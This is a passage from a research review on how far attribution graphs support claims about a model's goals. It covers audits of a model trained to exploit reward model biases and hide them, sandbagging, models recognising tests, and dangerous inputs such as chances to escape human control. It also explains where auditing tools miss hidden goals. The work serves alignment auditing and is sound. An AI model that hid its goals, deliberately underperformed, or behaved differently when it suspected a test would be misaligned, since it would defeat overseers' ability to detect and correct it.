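Each graph, together with its intervention, supports a claim about one prompt. The law-school example supports slightly more, because one intervention removed both a trained and a held-out behavior, which suggests that the two share a mechanism on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues claim much more in their recap, writing that the model is "thinking" about the biases "all the time" when it acts as the Assistant, and that it uses them to act in bias-appeasing ways "when appropriate".

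The evidence for "all the time" is the test on 100 conversations, since three graphs of three chosen moments could not support so general a claim. The graphs do help explain the result. In them, the bias features receive input from features for the conversation format, so we would expect the bias features to be active in any conversation. The test checked this without graphs, using only a record of when one feature was active. Even 100 successes in 100 trials leave room for occasional exceptions.

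The word "thinking", which the researchers put in quotation marks, goes beyond both kinds of evidence if it means more than that a concept is active. As Chalmers pointed out, a concept can be active without being something the model aims at. This model had been trained to hide its reasons, so the concept of reward model biases might be active partly because it helps the model avoid mentioning them. The interventions show that the bias features promoted biased responses on three prompts, but not what the same features were doing in the 100 test conversations, most of which may have offered no bias to exploit.

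The graphs contribute most to the claim "uses them when appropriate". A feature that is active in every conversation cannot explain why the model adds a rhyme after a poem but not after a list of law schools. In the graphs, the bias features combine with features for the current subject to select the behavior. But the graphs cover only four of the 52 biases, counting the encouragement to vote, and the researchers chose all three prompts because the model had misbehaved on them. To support "when appropriate", the researchers would also need prompts where a bias applied and the model ignored it, and prompts where no bias applied and the features had no effect.

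The claim that the model tends to do whatever it believes reward models like is supported mainly by the training record and the behavior of Marks and colleagues' model. The three graphs add little support. If the model hadn't been tested on held-out and newly introduced biases, its graphs would be hard to tell apart from those of a model with a long list of habits that all run through one shared feature.

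Lindsey and colleagues also knew before they started that the model had a hidden goal, what it was and which prompts would bring it out. Their transcoder had been trained on documents that described the goal, so it was likely to have a feature for it. They warn that in a real audit they might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but they see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss the computation that matters. They say that finding nothing wrong would count only modestly against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. The worked case therefore gives little support to absence claims.

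### The blind auditing game

In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues gave the same model to four teams who knew neither its goal nor how it had been trained. Three teams also received a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had no access to the data. After the teams' open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the model's 52 odd behaviors and asked for its root cause and any other behaviors with the same cause.

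The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the biases, and could then read the full list there or get it by questioning the model. Marks and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and note that a real model's training data may contain no small subset that explains its problem.

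None of this tested attribution graphs. The interpretability tool in the game was the sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder. It splits a model's activations into features but doesn't trace how they influence one another. The best-performing team gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that it activated. One researcher found the incriminating training data this way in 90 minutes.

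At first, Marks and colleagues thought this method had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then used the same text as the query for an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. It worked equally well, because the prompt and the documents both discussed unwanted behavior in AI systems. The features did better than semantic search when the starting point was one of the model's odd responses. Semantic search on an omelette recipe containing chocolate returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included ones for reward model biases. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

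Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent given the same challenge won 42% of the time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked how much the agents' success depended on tools that had learned from the fictional documents. They trained a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. It gave the agents features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward model biases, and it did not reliably help them find the root cause.

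If Lindsey and colleagues had used features like these, their three graphs would probably have contained a chocolate feature promoting chocolate and an emergency feature promoting 9-1-1, with no node connecting them. Each graph would have looked like evidence of a separate habit. The central node of the published graphs therefore depends on the choice of which documents to include, and investigators of an unknown goal would not know which ones they needed.

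Two results soften this conclusion. In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf autoencoder and still found a feature that was active where the model exploited several biases, from unnecessary decimal places to film recommendations. The feature was also active on the fictional documents. However, in the original Llama model it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might not have known how to interpret it, and nobody ran an auditing game to test this.

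Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built a tool that describes activations in plain words, using one copy of the model to write a description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. AI agents with this tool could identify the root cause without any training data. The tool's own training text contained no fictional documents either, but both copies started from the trained model, so they already contained some information about those documents. Descriptions of activations just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

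### Are planted goals unusually easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a goal by training a model intensively on one theme. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They examined 33 models that they or others had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they translated that difference into words, or added it to the model's activations as it wrote, the result often revealed the subject of the training.

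They gave these clues to an AI agent, which identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can reduce its errors by representing that theme whatever the input. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the effect, but sometimes weakened the planted belief.

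A feature active in 100 of 100 conversations looks a lot like a constantly represented theme, so a goal acquired in ordinary training might not be as visible. The parallel isn't exact, because Minder and colleagues found their traces in random web text, whereas the main bias feature was almost inactive in text without the conversation format. The 33 models also did not include the one trained to please reward models, whose 47 rewarded behaviors covered many subjects. But Sam Marks has acknowledged a related artifact in that model. When it was given an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the biases, and he expects the rate would have been close to zero if the fictional documents had been mixed into its original training data.

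The method of planting the goal also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors and had an AI investigator try to identify them. Some models learned their behavior from documents describing it, like those the Haiku model read in its first stage, and others from example conversations demonstrating it. Among models then given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read the model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those taught by documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for those taught by demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for either group. A goal that emerged from ordinary training, with no documents describing it, would probably resemble the harder cases, those taught by demonstrations.

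## Choosing which prompts to trace

Lindsey and colleagues traced their three reward-model prompts because the model had misbehaved on them. Most graphs that appear in an argument have passed several such filters. A researcher thought of the topic, the model showed the behavior and often had to answer correctly as well, the graph was readable, and the result was interesting enough to publish. The prompts that remain may differ systematically from the rest, which statisticians call a selection effect.

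Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the case studies they offer as "existence proofs" are "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". A biased sample can still show that a mechanism exists, but it can distort any claim about how often that mechanism operates.

### The topic and the wording

Researchers write prompts about behaviors that occur to them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the habit of picking tasks because they are simple to define and study "streetlight interpretability", which makes the field's methods look more widely applicable than they are. A similar bias affects the search for goals, because an investigator who suspects flattery will write prompts that invite it, while goals that nobody suspects get no prompts.

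The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is found. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing only the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Across three models, both circuits carried over to the other variant in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. A one-way result may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so counting only the 43 pairs probably understates how much the variants share.

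In one of the tasks, the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A researcher who asked only about the first object would not have seen this difference.

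*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports similar variation between sentence templates for a single grammatical task. In one case, an intervention based on the circuit from another sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones.

### Prompts on which the behavior occurs

It seems natural to study a behavior by tracing prompts where it occurs. Suppose an investigator collects 50 weak essays that the essay-reviewing model praised, and finds a feature for "the user wrote this" in 45 of the graphs. The feature looks like a cause of the praise. But if it is also active on 45 of 50 weak essays that the model criticized, it doesn't distinguish the two groups:

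P(feature | praise) / P(feature | criticism) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

If it were active on only 10 of the criticized essays, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the feature would be a good candidate. Someone who traces only praised essays learns the numerator and has to guess the denominator. Guessing is risky. In the reward-model case, the main bias feature was active in every test conversation, including those that gave the model no bias to exploit.

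Tracing only prompts where the model flattered the writer also makes the flattering mechanism look more decisive than it is. On other essays, that mechanism may have been active but overridden by a competing one, such as a mechanism for following the instruction "be blunt". The investigator never sees those cases, so praise seems to follow whenever the flattering mechanism is active.

Paired prompts help with both problems. The investigator writes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same essay introduced with "I wrote this" and with "A stranger wrote this", and traces both. Whatever the graphs have in common cannot explain a difference in the outputs. Pairs can also reveal features that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active on at least one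 prompt of each pair. They found the "can't answer" features, which a familiar name suppresses, without searching through tens of millions of inactive features.

A pair of prompts can also show that a guess about the mechanism is wrong. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They expected the model to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The model used different attention heads for the two prompts, one set that responds when a property fits the object and another that responds when it clashes. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input that controls these heads' attention, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

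Good prompt pairs are hard to write, because changing who wrote the essay may also change the tone of the request. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that this is harder for real failures, some of which involve thousands of tokens. They instead keep the prompt fixed and ask why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one. Either comparison can identify what made the difference in one case, but not how often it does so.

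### Prompts the model answers correctly

Circuit studies usually exclude tasks that a model does badly. Rai and colleagues, for example, follow earlier work and study each model only on tasks where it is reasonably accurate. A model that cannot add has no addition mechanism to find. But a model's errors also have causes, and an account based on its successes may leave them out.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with the full model on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. In the main task, the small model GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should choose "Mary". The researchers kept only the parts of the model in a proposed circuit, replaced everything else with average values, and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. Four circuits found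 by different methods agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuits usually gave the correct answer.

Errors are rare in this task (225 in a test set of 26,000 prompts), but rarity does not fully explain the gap. On a set of science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit in the model Gemma-2, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the right choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a rough approximation easily reverses. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, several gaps shrank, but the gaps on the name task remained. However, one circuit for a programming task reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

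Restoring some of the attention heads left out of the hand-built circuit for the name task raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore been missing the computations behind many of the errors.

Each of these circuits describes a whole task, whereas an attribution graph of a wrong answer would describe that particular answer, but only if someone traces the prompt. This matters for claims about a model's goals because a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, also gives wrong answers. Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly would discard those cases along with ordinary mistakes.

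### Prompts with readable graphs

The method fails more often on some kinds of computation than on others, so the quarter of prompts that gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight is not a random sample. The failures therefore cause bias as well as wasting time.

Attribution graphs don't explain how attention selects which earlier words to use. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph runs from features for "Sally" on the earlier word directly to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not how the model selected that word. The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and they report that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

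Graphs can also fail on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They find this unsurprising, since a transcoder is likely to do poorly on text unlike the text it usually processes. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange text, so graphs are likely to fail on many of the prompts that matter most to a safety investigator.

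Later tools have reduced the first blind spot. Kamath and colleagues break down an attention head's score into pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. For "Aunt Sally", they found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the heads' input, the model produced generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark an option as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the answer. But when they tried to trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, error terms hid the inputs from other words.

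Tan and colleagues found that such losses varied by subject when they studied failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, using a different kind of attribution graph that needs no transcoder. To analyze a failure, they had to identify the first wrong token and a replacement that would have put the model back on course. They managed this for 40.7% of the mathematics failures, 20.8% of the instruction-following failures, 19.6% of the coding failures and 17.0% of the failures in long agent tasks, which averaged 12,374 tokens. Mathematics lost the smallest share of cases at this stage, but many of the mathematics failures they could analyze stayed unexplained even after they read the graphs. In the other three subjects, the influence of the input words alone could explain most of the remaining failures.

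The resulting bias can be large. In an invented example, a model handles 1,000 prompts, 600 through mechanism A and 400 through mechanism B. B relies heavily on attention, so its graphs are rarely readable.

| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share with a readable graph | 40% | 5% | 26% |
| Readable graphs | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Share of all readable graphs | 92% | 8% | 100% |

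Mechanism A drives 60% of the prompts but appears in 92% of the readable graphs. If p is A's true share, and r(A) and r(B) are the two rates of readability, then:

A's share of readable graphs = p × r(A) / [p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B)] = 0.24 / 0.26 ≈ 0.92

Tracing ten times as many prompts would give about 2,600 readable graphs, and A would still appear in 92% of them. The overall readability rate doesn't show the bias either. It is 26% here, close to Anthropic's "about a quarter", but it would be the same without any bias if 26% of the graphs for each mechanism were readable.

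If the investigator knew the two rates, they could undo the distortion by dividing 240 by 0.40 and 20 by 0.05, which gives back 600 and 400. In practice the rates are unknown, because an unreadable graph doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it. A drove at least the 240 prompts where it was visible and at most 980, if it also drove all 740 unreadable ones, so its true share is between 24% and 98%. A test that works without a readable graph would narrow this range. For example, the investigator could suppress A's central features on all 1,000 prompts and count how often the output changes, though the count would miss prompts where a backup pathway produces the same output.

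### Results worth publishing

Researchers also choose which readable graphs to show. Lindsey and colleagues state that their highlighted examples are success cases and that they focused on "interesting" circuits, although many of the active features in a graph play a basic, obvious role. This choice suits a paper that introduces a method, but for a claim about goals, it favors graphs that suggest strategy over graphs that suggest habit. If twenty teams look for a hidden goal and one finds a suggestive graph, readers will probably see only that graph.

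Lindsey and colleagues tried to pick their cases before running the interventions that validate the graphs. If they kept to this, they did not choose cases because they passed, so the interventions are better evidence that each graph is correct. But the interventions don't measure how typical the cases are.

### Ways of drawing prompts

The most direct way to support a population claim is to draw prompts at random from real use. OpenAI has done this at scale to study behavior, though not to build graphs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers keep the opening of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and have a new model write the next reply. They tested it on about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety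 Before Release* reports that for GPT-5.4, the replies correctly predicted whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where its rate changed by at least half. A baseline built from deliberately challenging prompts was correct in 54%, little better than chance.

Random samples have gaps too. OpenAI's sample included only users who allow their data to be used, and outside investigators have no access to such logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores public conversations as a substitute. A few hundred random draws will probably miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Random sampling also does not solve the readability problem, since the bias in the invented example would be the same if its 1,000 prompts were a perfect random sample.

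Sampling by category ensures that rare kinds of prompts are included. The investigator divides the population into types, samples each type separately, and then weights the results by how common each type is. Suppose 98% of conversations are ordinary and 2% are attempts to get around safeguards, and a mechanism operates on 90% of the ordinary sample and 20% of the sample of attempts. Its overall share is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 89%. An unweighted average would give 55%. The separate figures may matter more than the total, because the mechanism usually doesn't operate when someone tries to get around safeguards.

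This design is only as good as its categories. In response to recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret, the pseudonymous post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts the researchers used. It suggests adding gibberish, strings known to confuse models, system prompts, malicious requests, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Because circuits vary so much between phrasings, the wording of a request should be a category too.

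Deliberately searching for counterexamples is the most efficient way to refute a claim. If someone claims that a model always works for its users' approval, a few well-chosen prompts may refute this faster than thousands of random ones. But such a search doesn't show how common a behavior is, as the 54% baseline suggests. If it finds no counterexample, how much that supports the claim depends on how thorough and imaginative the search was.

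Investigators can combine any of these designs with a list of prompts fixed in advance, which prevents them from dropping prompts that contradict their hypothesis or adding prompts until they get the graph they want. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they note that they did not preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. OpenAI's researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before they looked at real usage. Fixing a list doesn't make it representative. Early graphs also often suggest better prompts, so one option is to explore with one set of prompts and reserve a second set for the test.

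### Situations that nobody can sample

Some of the situations that a goal claim covers are too dangerous to test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could really succeed at misbehaving there, for example by escaping human control. Investigators can't check whether the AI would refuse such an opportunity without giving it one. Developers therefore have to infer safe behavior on dangerous inputs from behavior on safe ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes." In sampling terms, dangerous inputs have no chance of being drawn, so no weighting of the other prompts can make up for their absence.

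Carlsmith adds that safe inputs become scarcer as models become more capable. For example, a system good enough at hacking may have a dangerous option on almost any computer. Some harmless situations are also out of reach, such as a world where someone has cured cancer or tasks that take many months.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Developers also need a model to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. But confidence in a friend draws on long experience with people, and investigators have much less experience with AI systems. He proposes studying similar transitions among safe inputs. For instance, an investigator could use attribution graphs to trace a series of harmless tasks with growing opportunities to cheat, and see whether the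 same mechanism operates throughout.

Researchers can stage a dangerous situation instead of using a real one, but models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

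Models sometimes notice, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in scheming evaluations. There are also signs of this in models' activations. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on activations could tell test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

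A graph of a staged temptation may show how the model behaves when it recognizes a test. Investigators can look for features that represent being tested and suppress them, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behavior. If the output changes, the original graph was a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the investigators may have missed some relevant features. Replayed real conversations look more natural to models, but they contain only the opportunities to misbehave that users have already given the model.

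### What to record

Tan and colleagues set a useful precedent by publishing, for each benchmark, the number of failures they began with, the share they could analyze, and how many of those stayed unexplained. For a set of graphs offered as evidence about a goal, a full record would include:

- the population that the claim covers, the rule for drawing prompts from it, and the situations in it that nobody could sample;
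- the number of prompts drawn, traced, read successfully and published, broken down by category;
- the standard for a readable graph, fixed before tracing, and the reason for each failure, such as attention or error terms;
- the model's output on every prompt, including those where it answered wrongly or did not show the behavior;
- every wording tried, including the abandoned ones;
- any sign that the model recognized a test.

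## Deciding whether graphs from different prompts show the same mechanism

To say that a mechanism operates on 80% of requests for feedback, investigators must trace a set of those requests and decide whether each graph shows the mechanism. Graphs from different prompts almost never match node for node, so investigators have to decide which differences matter.

An investigator can miss a goal by splitting one mechanism into several, or infer a goal the model doesn't have by merging several mechanisms into one. Suppose the essay-reviewing model praises 100 essays, 60 because the user wrote them and 40 because they have a polished style that the model associates with good work. The graphs for the first 60 may contain slightly different features for "the user wrote this", and an investigator who treats each variant as a separate mechanism will see a dozen small habits and miss the flattery.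 An investigator who groups all 100 graphs under "praises the essay" will wrongly conclude that the model always flatters.

Most of the evidence on how to avoid these mistakes comes from small models with no more than about two billion parameters. Much of it also concerns circuits that researchers found by methods other than attribution graphs.

### Feature splitting

Transcoders often show feature splitting, where they learn several narrow features instead of the one broad feature a reader would expect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features became more specific as the transcoder got larger.

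A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Graphs of two prompts that differ only in the city could then have different nodes for the same step.

Both effects lower any measure of overlap that counts individual features. For example, a mechanism might have four steps, with several near-duplicate transcoder features for each. Two prompts could trigger all four steps but activate the same feature at only one. The two graphs would then contain seven distinct features and share one, an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14, even though the mechanism is identical.

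Grouping features by hand solves this problem within one graph but not across graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalizes. They tried to automate the grouping, but no single method covered all the groups they needed. Smaller transcoders would have broader features but would capture less of the model's computation.

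Another option is to group features before looking at the graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) adopts a procedure by Birardi and Paulo, which records how strongly each feature responds to a small, fixed set of test prompts and uses explicit rules to group features with similar responses. The groups would be the same for every traced prompt, so an investigator could compare two graphs group by group. Friedman and Song released a tool for this but did not evaluate it. Their experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggest that interventions work better on groups than on single features, because changing a single feature rarely changed the model's output much.

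Grouping can also cause the opposite mistake, making different mechanisms look the same, if the labels are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Because there are only about 10,000 such problems, they could check each feature on all of them, which exposed errors in labels they had based on examples of text. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59. The sum of 37 + 58 is also 95, but the feature should be inactive there, because the model has to look up 7 + 8 instead.

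With the correct label, the two problems use different early features that feed the same later ones. Whether this is one mechanism depends on the description. "The model looks up the last digit from the last digits of the two numbers" covers both problems, while "the model adds 6 and 9" covers only one, so an investigator has to choose the level of description before comparing graphs. For a claim about a goal, the description has to cover whatever selects among outputs. Features such as "the user wants approval" are harder to define than arithmetic features because nobody can list every input on which they should be active.

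### Prompt families

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, asked whether a model uses a single circuit for a given task. They used the name-completion task about Mary, John and the apple, with 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient's name came either first ("Mary and John … John gave") or second ("John and Mary … John gave"). Each of the 30 combinations had 100 prompts, for 3,000 in total.

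In each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method works backward from the output, looking for the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. A signal is what an earlier part of the model writes along one direction that the head reads. The method doesn't use a transcoder.

To compare two circuits, they treated each as a set of parts and computed the Jaccard distance:

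distance = 1 − (number of parts in both circuits) / (number of parts in either circuit)

The distance ranges from 0 for identical circuits to 1 for circuits with nothing in common. The two graphs in the "four steps" example have a distance of 0.86. A clustering procedure then merged the closest circuits into groups called prompt families.

No model had a single circuit for the task, and the families differed by model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor separated them cleanly, and circuits for prompts of the same type differed about as much as circuits in general. An investigator therefore can't assume that the families found in one model apply to another, or that the most obvious difference between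 prompts is the one that separates their circuits.

The groups were clearer when the researchers counted the particular signals passed between components than when they counted only the components or only the connections. This difference is measurable evidence of the risk of merging, because two circuits can use the same components to pass different information.

For each family, Franco and colleagues picked as representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This circuit comes from an actual prompt, whereas an average over the family could combine parts that the model never uses together. They then compared GPT-2 Small's two representatives. One attention head received almost the same signals in both. In another case, different heads received similar signals, as if one stood in for the other. The head that copies the chosen name to the output appeared in both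 circuits but received very different signals in each.

The researchers traced this last difference to how the model identified the recipient's name. When the name came second, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head used that mark to find it. A name that came first could not have this mark, so the model identified it through more general cues about position and parallel structure. Someone who compared only the components would have seen the same head copying the right name and concluded that the mechanism was the same.

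A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. The descriptions distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so the explanation is better supported in GPT-2 Small than a similar one would be in Gemma.

But low overlap does not always mean a different mechanism. Franco and colleagues compared two Pythia families whose prompts differed mainly in whether the characters were "working at" or "commuting to" a place. The signals matched almost one to one, usually in the same heads, with the names and objects swapped. Franco and colleagues suggest that Pythia often reuses the same routing across families, but they did not test whether one family's circuit could do the task on another family's prompts.

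### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The task is the same whatever the words are, so they could change only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and drew three separate samples of words for each. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

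An automated method found the circuits by removing connections between attention heads and MLPs whenever doing so hardly changed the output. Each circuit applies to a whole set of prompts.

Judged by circuit overlap alone, the models seemed to treat rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band were more alike than circuits from different bands. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but it was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation came from the search itself, since even a fresh sample of words from the same band gave a circuit with mostly different connections.

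The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered:

- They took the connections that every condition shared and added those found in only one band. The additions helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band.
- They kept only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the fully shared connections and the complete circuits.
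- They replaced the model's internal activations on one prompt with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". The model has several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the inputs influence which ones the search keeps.

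Finding no difference is informative only if the tests can detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give an answer memorized in training. Switching off components confirmed that, in six of the trained models, the two rules relied on different parts. In those six, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

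The tests could have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and they could not detect specialization in individual features or token positions. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave broadly the same result, but most of the evidence comes from one very simple task.

A transfer test should run in both directions, because the conclusion can depend on the direction tested. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for rarer words were larger. The test should also keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Doing so raised the apparent accuracy of the shared connections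 by 22–85 percentage points, so almost any circuit would have seemed to transfer.

### Many circuits for one task

A deliberate search for different circuits should find even more variety than small changes to the input do. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the name-completion task with all other connections set to zero. After each search, they added a penalty for reusing connections they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, yet both chose the right name every time.

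As Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had only three connections, and the search still found a good circuit when the researchers ruled out any one of them. They conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid way to do the task and shouldn't be called *the* mechanism.

Their results show what parts of the model can do in isolation, which may differ from what the whole model does. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were a complete backup running alongside the first, accuracy should have stayed much higher. An attribution graph avoids part of this problem because it measures influence in the full model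 on a particular prompt and does not search for a subset that can do the task alone.

Attribution graphs also depend on other choices, such as the transcoder and the pruning cutoff, and such choices can change circuits a lot. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would reach the same explanation if they picked different reasonable settings. The test varied seven choices for GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task: how to score connections, how to switch them off, what to replace them with, how to measure success, how large a circuit to keep, how to word the prompts and which prompts to sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

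Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Early layers were rated most responsible in about 48% of the circuits and late layers in 44%. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the rate fell to 27%. At a fixed size, the circuits were also more consistent than randomly chosen ones, so they carry information about the model. But an analyst who reports a single circuit doesn't know whether other reasonable settings would have contradicted it.

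Mahale also tested Bayat Makou and colleagues' idea that circuits with different structures do the same thing, using their measures. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a given prompt right 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable, since two students who each get most answers right will often be right together. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

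A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

### Can both results be right?

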